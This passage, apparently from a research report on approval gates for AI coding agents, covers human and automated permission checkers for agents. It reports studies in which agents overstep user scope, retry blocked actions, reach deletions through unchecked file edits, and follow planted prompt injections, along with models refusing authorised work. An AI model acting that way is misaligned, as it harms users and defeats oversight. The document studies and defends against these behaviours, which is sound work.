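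The main criticism of this approach is that the extra information may matter more than the immune-inspired design. Twycross and colleagues acknowledge that better-established algorithms might do as well or better with the same signals. They also chose the signals after looking at how memory and file use varied in normal and attack sessions, and built all 20 attack scenarios from four recorded attacks. On the same data, the dendritic cell algorithm caught every attack but flagged 83% of normal scenarios, so a design based on danger theory can still produce many false alarms.

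### Why the benefit reverses at an approval gate

LISYS keeps a detector that has raised an alarm only if both signals are present, and the file server system raises an alarm only if both are present. The second signal reduces false alarms in both systems. An approval gate runs an action only if both signals are present, so adding the second signal causes more wrongful blocks, the gate's equivalent of false alarms. The threefold reduction in false alarms in LISYS is therefore no evidence that a two-signal gate would interrupt users less often.

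The difference can be large. On the file server, a gate that let a scenario continue only if its system calls, memory use and file use all looked familiar would have stopped all 40 scenarios, including the 20 normal ones. A gate that judged single actions would do better, because each scenario contained more than two dozen sessions, giving it many chances to look unusual.

The rarity of attacks strengthens the case for requiring a second signal in an intrusion detector. If one scenario in 1,000 contained an attack and the error rates stayed the same, requiring both signals for an alarm would avoid about 3,000 false alarms for each additional attack missed. At a gate, rarity weakens the case for a second signal, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

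Signs of damage are also hard to use at a gate, because an action does no damage until it runs. The gate would have to try the action on a copy first, for example by deleting the branches from a copy of the project and checking whether anything stopped working. Hofmeyr avoids this problem in his plan for automatic responses by assuming that a network can tolerate losing a few computers, much as the body can tolerate losing red cells.

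## Experiments with people as the confirming signal

Hofmeyr tested costimulation with a simulated operator who never made a mistake. More recent experiments have measured how often real people confirm actions they should refuse. In every experiment that reports a rate, people approved a far larger share of harmful actions than the 10% assumed for the confirmer in the earlier worked example.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

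In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

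The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's permission checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. The checker's block rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue explains only part of this, because even at the start Anthropic's testers did worse than the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation, who still catches 20% of dangerous actions. The later fall may also reflect which testers saw the dangerous prompt late. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show the dangerous one, so careless testers may have been overrepresented in that group.

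Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn during the session to expect more. That makes the test more like ordinary work than one where every second request is an attack. It was less realistic in that the testers had no files of their own at risk and may have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. People protecting their own work might read more carefully, but so might people who know they are being evaluated. Anthropic sells the checker that did better, and it published the result to explain why it was making that checker the default.

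Anthropic does not say how many benign commands the testers refused, which is the largest gap in the results. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have achieved the same score without recognising any danger. Indirect evidence comes from daily use of Claude Code, where users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused benign prompts at a similar rate, their early rate of 17% shows some ability to spot danger, and their late rate of 5% shows very little. But the users and testers were different people working on different tasks.

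### What a person adds to a checker

Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the checker allowed. These two figures are enough to work out the whole table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

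A gate that required both approvals would have let 110 of the dangerous commands run, compared with 910 if it had relied on the testers alone and 116 if it had relied on the checker alone. A company that already uses such a checker would therefore gain very little by also asking a person to approve everything the checker allows.

If the testers' errors had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, but they refused only six. They refused 5% of the commands the checker allowed and 15% of those it blocked. Chance alone would produce such a large difference in fewer than one study in 100. The most likely reason is that some commands look more dangerous than others, both to people and to the model.

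By the formula given earlier, the correlation between the two sets of errors is about 0.09. The testers approved so much that it could not have exceeded 0.14. A correlation of 0.09 was enough to remove more than half of the small benefit that an equally accurate independent reviewer would have brought.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, a confirmer who approves tagged harmful actions at the testers' rate of 86% prevents about 0.27 wrongful executions, compared with 1.8 at the earlier rate of 10%. If the number of extra wrongful blocks stays at 98, the confirmation is worth having only when a harmful execution is more than about 360 times as bad as a wrongful block, up from 54 times.

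Nobody ran the two checks together in this experiment. The testers did not know what the checker had decided, so the table cannot show how they would behave in a combined system. People might read a command less carefully if they knew the checker had already approved it, or more carefully if they saw only the few commands it had flagged as doubtful.

### Showing what an action would complete

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient,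 and the file name looks ordinary, but the prompt does not show the earlier step in which the agent copied the raw rows.

Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The plainest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but picked out the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It left the volunteer to judge whether that broke the instructions.

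| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers approved harmful requests less than half as often when the prompt stated the combined effect as when it gave a short description. They also took twice as long per decision and refused 14.2% of benign requests, up from 8.3%. Part of the improvement came from greater caution about all requests, but most of it did not, since the volunteers refused 37 more harmful requests and only seven more benign ones.

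Most of the benefit came from giving people the missing facts. Assembling those facts into a statement may also help, but this is less certain. After adjustment for the type of task and other differences, volunteers who saw a statement of the combined effect approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than those who saw the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement saved about five seconds per decision. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each prompt.

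For the branch deletion, a prompt of this kind would show the command, quote the user's request to "clean up old branches", list the branches that would be deleted from the server, and show which of them colleagues had changed recently. The user could then notice that the agent had misunderstood.

Such a prompt introduces a new source of correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues gave the volunteers correct statements, but in real use a monitoring program has to work out where each file came from. In a separate test without volunteers, their monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported incomplete evidence for the other six. When the monitor misses a violation, the prompt shows nothing wrong, and the reviewer will probably miss it too. Hossain and colleagues propose an experiment with deliberately wrong statements to find out how often reviewers notice the errors.

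They also let the monitor block actions by itself, with two small language models as the agents. Without the monitor, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. With it, they did so in six and seven, and each completed four fewer of its 120 benign runs. A program can therefore act on much of this evidence without taking up anyone's time. The runs differed from the volunteers' cases, however, so we can't conclude that the monitor was more accurate than a person who could see the same evidence.

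### Rules that put off the decision

Asking people to set rules in advance might avoid hurried decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a test of this idea with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

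One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. People in the last group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them, or require the assistant to ask every time.

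| Who decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model, then participant | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Participant's rules, then participant | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The group with rules also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because people also had to write the rules.

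A rule can serve as an authorisation tag only if it permits or forbids an action, and an "ask" rule does neither. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so the later confirmation was usually the only signal left, and participants often approved. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

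Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of them without blocking any necessary work. Even so, most participants (23 of 35) chose "ask", and ten chose "never". Keeping the choice open was reasonable because they could not know in advance which actions would come up, but it also left them open to changing their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should handle several sample actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt about a matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

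When prompted about overreach, participants with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything and 46% in the group with the model. These figures are not fully comparable, because "never" rules had already removed some actions that participants objected to. That cannot explain the whole difference, since the group with rules also blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already protected themselves, but participants were not asked why they approved. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how much protection a system gives.

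In the group with the model, a participant's confirmation could overrule the model's check. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones, for participants to decide on. If the gate had required approval from both the model and the participant, no overreach would have run, but the assistant could not have booked the airport ride that the user had asked for. In the actual design, one approval was enough, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, and participants approved almost half of the overreach actions.

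Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In each group, at least 84% of the participants who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and some of them probably thought it was a good idea. A real user can extend an agent's authority at any time. The study measured overreach against the tasks it had assigned, so it cannot distinguish careless approvals from deliberate decisions to allow something extra. The money and messages were also pretend, which may have made people more relaxed.

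The assignment to groups was not fully random either, because the researcher recruited extra participants for the rules-only group. The difference was similar among the people recruited before that, at 25.0 percentage points, although only 16 of them had written rules. The groups also differed in more than one way, so the study compares three complete designs and does not isolate the effect of writing rules.

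### How often harm turns up in a test

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and in the study of rules, 39% of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 other prompts. Harmful actions are probably much rarer in everyday work, which affects both the value of a confirmation and the way people give it.

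Even if reviewers behave the same way, a better prompt is worth less when harmful actions are rare. Take 10,000 actions again, 10 of them harmful, and suppose that reviewers respond as they did to Hossain and colleagues' prompts. Replacing the short description with the combined effect would prevent about three wrongful executions, add about 580 wrongful blocks and take 47 more hours. Leaving the time aside, the change would be worthwhile only if a wrongful execution were more than about 190 times as bad as a wrongful block. In the experiment, where harmful and benign requests were equally common, the same prompt prevented 37 wrongful executions and added only seven wrongful blocks.

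People would probably behave differently, however. Someone who keeps seeing harmful requests has good reason to be suspicious of the next one, unlike someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands. If harm is rarer, people should therefore refuse both benign and harmful actions less often, which would waste less time on the benign ones but let more of the harmful ones through. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often they occur.

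The existing results fit this expectation but do not test it. People approved 55% of harmful requests when half of all requests were harmful and the prompt was plain, and 86% of dangerous commands when each person saw only one. The two experiments also used different tasks and different kinds of people. A proper test would keep those the same and change only the share of harmful actions.

Such tests are expensive. Hossain and colleagues obtained 480 decisions about harmful requests from 80 people. Anthropic showed each person only one dangerous prompt, so it needed 1,053 people for 1,053 decisions. Planting known-bad actions in a company's own review queue, as suggested earlier, would be cheaper, as long as the software did not carry them out.

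### The second nurse

Hospitals have long required two people to confirm some actions that may be impossible to undo. Before a patient receives certain medicines, a second nurse checks details such as the drug, the dose and the patient's identity. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works without hearing what the first concluded. In a primed double-check, the first nurse shares some of the answers, such as the drug and the dose, and the second may simply agree.

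In a simulation study published in 2026, researchers compared single checks with independent double-checks by 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They planted errors in the medicines, giving the nurses 640 chances to catch one across 1,160 doses. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs caught 78%. That improvement is roughly half of what we would expect if the second nurse missed only a third of the errors the first had missed, in which case pairs would catch about 89%.

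Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs, which raised their detection rate from 63% to 83%. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Knowing that a colleague would check afterwards seems to have made them less careful, which supports the earlier concern that a second signal can weaken the first. Double-checking also added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

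An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found that pairs of nurses identified more errors than nurses working alone, although the pairs still missed many. A check can fail even when it covers the right step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake.

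Independent double-checks were rare in daily practice at a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers followed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 (1%) received one, while 92.5% received a primed check, in which the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check. The error rate was almost the same either way, at 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, however minor.

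A hospital relying only on its own records would have seen almost perfect compliance. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how this can happen on children's wards that require two signatures. Staff who were short of time had come to use primed checks to get the second signature. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the obstacles, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse checked independently. Likewise, a software log showing that every command was approved does not show that each one was independently checked.

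When nurses in Sydney asked for a double-check that the policy did not require, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for similar doses that only one nurse checked. The difference remained after adjustment for the nurses' experience and other factors. It could still reflect differences between nurses who ask for help and those who don't, but it suggests that confirmation works better when someone has a reason to want it.

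The wider evidence is thin. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 studies, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In reply, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an organisation that advises hospitals, published *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. The institute agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent double-checks if hospitals use them selectively.

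When errors are rare, double-checking can take many hours of staff time for each error it prevents. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checks. That is one error prevented for about every 1,160 double-checks. The second nurse in Sydney spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which would come to about 124 hours for each error prevented. The two figures come from different hospitals with different definitions of an error, so this is only an indication of scale. That much time could be justified for a potentially fatal dose of chemotherapy, but not for a vitamin tablet.

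Software can enforce independence between checks that is hard to maintain on a busy ward. An approval gate usually primes the user by showing the agent's proposed command before asking for approval. For the branch deletion, the gate could instead ask the user to select the branches to delete before showing the agent's list, and run the command only if the two lists match. This would take longer, and the experiments described here did not test it. It makes sense only for the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm, but there it would prevent the user from approving a list without reading it.

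### A legal requirement for two people

European Union law will soon require two human confirmations in one use of AI. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the start date as 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply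 by 2 August 2030. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may know what the first decided. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An organisation might therefore try to comply with a primed check, in which the second person already knows the first person's decision. Primed checks made no measurable difference where double-checking was required in Sydney.

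## Tests of automated checkers and of the authorisation they are given

A permission checker can supply the confirming signal without interrupting anyone. Anthropic's checker easily outperformed the 1,053 testers, but the comparison used commands that were clearly dangerous. Many harmful actions look ordinary and are harmful only because they go beyond what the user meant to permit, and checkers do much worse on these.

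### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's checker is part of its auto mode, whose design Anthropic described in March 2026. Each tool call goes through up to three steps:

1. Claude Code immediately runs calls that only read or search files, and calls that match a narrow permission the user set earlier, such as running a code formatter. It ignores permissions broad enough to cover almost any command, such as one for all Python scripts.
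2. It also runs edits to files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. It sends everything else to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The checker is a language model. It compares the call with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

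The checker has two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a call, a second stage examines the same material, reasoning step by step before it answers. Claude Code blocks the call only if both stages flag it.

Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

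### Keeping the agent's arguments from the checker

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own comments or the results of those calls.

An agent that has misread a request may defend its mistake persuasively, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. A checker that reads this defence could adopt the same mistake. Without the agent's arguments, the checker has to form its own view of the command, which should lower the correlation ρ between its errors and the agent's.

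Tool results pose a different danger, because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. A checker that never receives the results cannot follow those instructions. The agent still has to read the results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attack.

When Anthropic added the agent's comments and the tool results to the checker's input, the checker became worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but oversteps its permission. A checker that received only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

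Withholding tool results also has a drawback. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

When one agent hands part of its work to a second, the first agent's instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be, so whatever they request looks authorised to the checker. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the checker can still compare it with what the user wrote.

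### What the reasoning stage changes

Anthropic measured the quick filter alone and both stages together.

| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongful blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 benign calls, the filter alone would block 850, and the two stages together block 40. The reasoning stage therefore reverses about 95% of the filter's mistaken blocks, letting through 810 legitimate actions. It also reverses about 11% of the filter's correct blocks on overeager actions, which lets more dangerous actions through.

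Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are 10 harmful actions and roughly 10,000 benign ones. The reasoning stage then causes about one more wrongful execution and prevents about 810 wrongful blocks. This trade-off is worthwhile unless a wrongful execution is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block.

This part of auto mode has two stages, but either can approve an action alone, whereas a two-signal gate requires both signals. The reasoning stage can overturn a block but never an approval. Sah and Stiglitz would call this arrangement a polyarchy.

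The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused one or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the checker treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The confirming signal failed because the checker inferred too much from a vague tag, the user's instruction.

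### After a block

When the checker blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. A wrongful block therefore usually means the agent has to retry once. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

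Codex has similar limits. According to OpenAI, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten within a rolling window of 50.

These limits guard against an agent that repeats a harmful action until the checker happens to approve it. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, such an agent would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a checker will often give the same answer to the same command, but even a limit of three attempts doesn't rule out approval by chance.

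Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic has since responded, mainly by giving the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The software looks up these facts itself, so they add evidence without adding the agent's arguments. Across the attacks that Apollo shared and those it held back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

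Anthropic also introduced a rule that the checker should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user directly requests them. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule works like the protection marks discussed earlier.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent checker in Codex. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which can lead it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, so a separate agent decides whether to approve an action.

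Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's checker does, including evidence from tools but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, but rarely does.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, this second rate dropped to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

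OpenAI compared Auto-review's decisions on a sample of real requests with users' own approvals. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests, so if the users were right, it wrongly blocked about 0.9%. After a denial, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time.

Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection for Anthropic in July 2026, using 72 attacks repeated ten times each. Attacks on Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.0% of the time without Auto-review and 5.8% with it. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, much less than OpenAI's 99.3% might suggest. The attacks differed from OpenAI's, and OpenAI had already released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

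No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models with no checker, so the test provides little evidence of what Anthropic's checker added.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Auto-review also never checks actions inside the sandbox, so it would not catch any harm an agent could do there.

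### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were clear about the goal but often vague about its limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target and how many things they could match. For example, a user might write "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when colleagues have jobs with almost identical names.

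A fixed rule determines which targets each request covers, based on the ticket, the owner and the environment. Ji and colleagues ran the requests in isolated test environments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Out-of-scope actions that ran | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
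| 160 that the checker assessed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The checker blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it assessed and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was not evidence that an action was out of scope.

The edits inside the project are a separate problem, because auto mode runs them without a check. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited a project file that recorded which files existed, which in the test environment had the same effect as deleting them. Version history is a reasonable safeguard for source code, but it helps less when a file controls something outside the project. A gate should therefore require confirmation based on an action's effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

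The checker was stricter on high-impact systems, where misses fell from 88% to 75% but wrongful blocks rose from 9% to 35%. It missed a larger share of out-of-scope actions when the request named one target than when it covered many. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to the size of a command instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user, though differences between the tasks explain part of this pattern.

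The benchmark is a stress test that places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its error rates should not be applied to ordinary work. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

### Checkers cannot apply rules that nobody stated

A checker might approve an out-of-scope action because it misapplied a rule or because it never had the rule. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues distinguished between these explanations. They ran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Qwen Team. They recorded every action sent to a checker and counted an action as out of scope if it touched any target outside the permitted set.

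| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The table does not rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

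When the user named the target, Claude Code and Codex never went out of scope, and Qwen Code did in 3% of requests. With the broadest wording, the rates rose to 31% each for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

Yang and colleagues then sent the recorded actions back to the checkers, without running them, and changed one condition at a time.

#### Stronger models and more information

Replacing each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company did not reliably help. Codex's wrong approvals rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35.

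Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but this was because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage in all 197 cases, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Trębacz and colleagues had reported that stronger models were better at judging risk and the user's intentions. Both findings can be true if a stronger model makes better use of the evidence in a request but cannot supply a restriction that the request leaves out.

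More information about the targets did not help overall either. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge 227 of the actions under a common procedure. The models wrongly approved 58% of the out-of-scope actions at first, 62% when they also received tool outputs, and 59% when they also received details such as each target's owner. But wrongful blocks fell from 25% to 16%.

The reason was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the earlier tool outputs. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Telling the checker who owned the files would not have helped, because it had no information that colleagues' files were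 off limits.

#### Adding the missing rules

The researchers then added a scope statement to each request, specifying the permitted environment and owner, and usually the software component, but not individual targets. One statement, for example, limited deletion to files in the development environment that were owned by the user Alex and part of the "auth" component. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

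| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the statement | Authorised actions blocked, without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. Making a checker stricter or more lenient normally reduces one kind and increases the other, so this is good evidence that the statements helped the checkers tell the two groups apart. The range for Codex comes from two runs, and its fall in wrongful blocks could be due to chance.

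The starting figures differ from those in the previous table because the checkers made their decisions again. In three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16. An agent that resubmits an unchanged command may therefore get a different answer.

More information about the targets helped once the rules were explicit. In the common procedure, the scope statements cut wrong approvals from 58% to 9%. Tool outputs reduced them further to 2%, and details about each target brought them to 1%.

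The effect was largest when the agent cancelled jobs. A cancellation command may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output. The models approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had a scope statement but no tool outputs, and 4% when they also had the tool outputs.

This is the drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs. As a compromise, the software could look up the job's owner itself and pass only that fact to the checker. The checker could then apply the rule without reading text that an attacker or the agent wrote.

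#### When low risk replaces permission

Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them. All 16 had a medium risk rating, and the checker's explanations for 15 of them mentioned that the action was reversible or limited.

If Codex had blocked every action with a low authorisation rating, it would have wrongly approved 6 of the 84 actions instead of 22, but it might also have blocked some authorised ones. A two-signal gate treats permission and risk as separate requirements, so low risk cannot make up for missing permission.

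#### Agents that know the scope

Finally, Yang and colleagues gave the agents the scope statements and reran all 128 tasks with each product. None of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 runs. Without the statements, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes.

The share of tasks that ended in the right state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

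All the evidence on wrong approvals comes from one benchmark whose designers made it deliberately ambiguous. The researchers took the scope statements from the benchmark's answers, so every statement was correct and complete. Real users will forget restrictions or state them wrongly. A wrong statement would probably mislead both the agent and the checker, and a second signal is supposed to catch that kind of shared error. The study included no attackers who adapted to the checker's answers.

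### Other ways of making authorisation explicit

A company can write precise rules once instead of asking for a scope statement with every request. Beno (2026) tested this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, using 2,643 synthetic tool calls and rules such as a ban on permanently deleting data. Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes approval software. The study compared decision models, which return probabilities rather than text, with two general models.

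With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models found 85% to 90% of hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Beno then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. Detection improved for all 23 models available for this comparison, and false alarms fell for 21.

For one fast model, Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and interruptions fell from 77 to 12 of 252 harmless actions. As in Yang and colleagues' study, the added text stated the same boundaries that were used to decide the correct answers, which here came from two language models. Rules written by ordinary users may therefore help less.

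Jev typically answered in 120 milliseconds. At that speed, the 9,792 confirmations in the earlier example would take about 20 minutes instead of 27 hours, and at Beno's prices they would cost about $4.50. Delay is therefore a much weaker objection to automated confirmation than to human confirmation.

An authorisation tag can also be a label that the software attaches. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had the agent's own model decide whether to carry out a request, with no separate checker. The benchmark contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request is the same, but the user or document author has permission in only one of the two.

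Ten models refused 40% of unauthorised requests on average when they were given no labels. They refused 86% when the software listed what the session was allowed to do and labelled each document with who wrote it and whether the software had verified the author. They still failed to complete 37% of authorised requests, compared with 39% without the labels. In 22% of 500 such failures that were audited, the model had refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel records, even though the user was allowed to use it.

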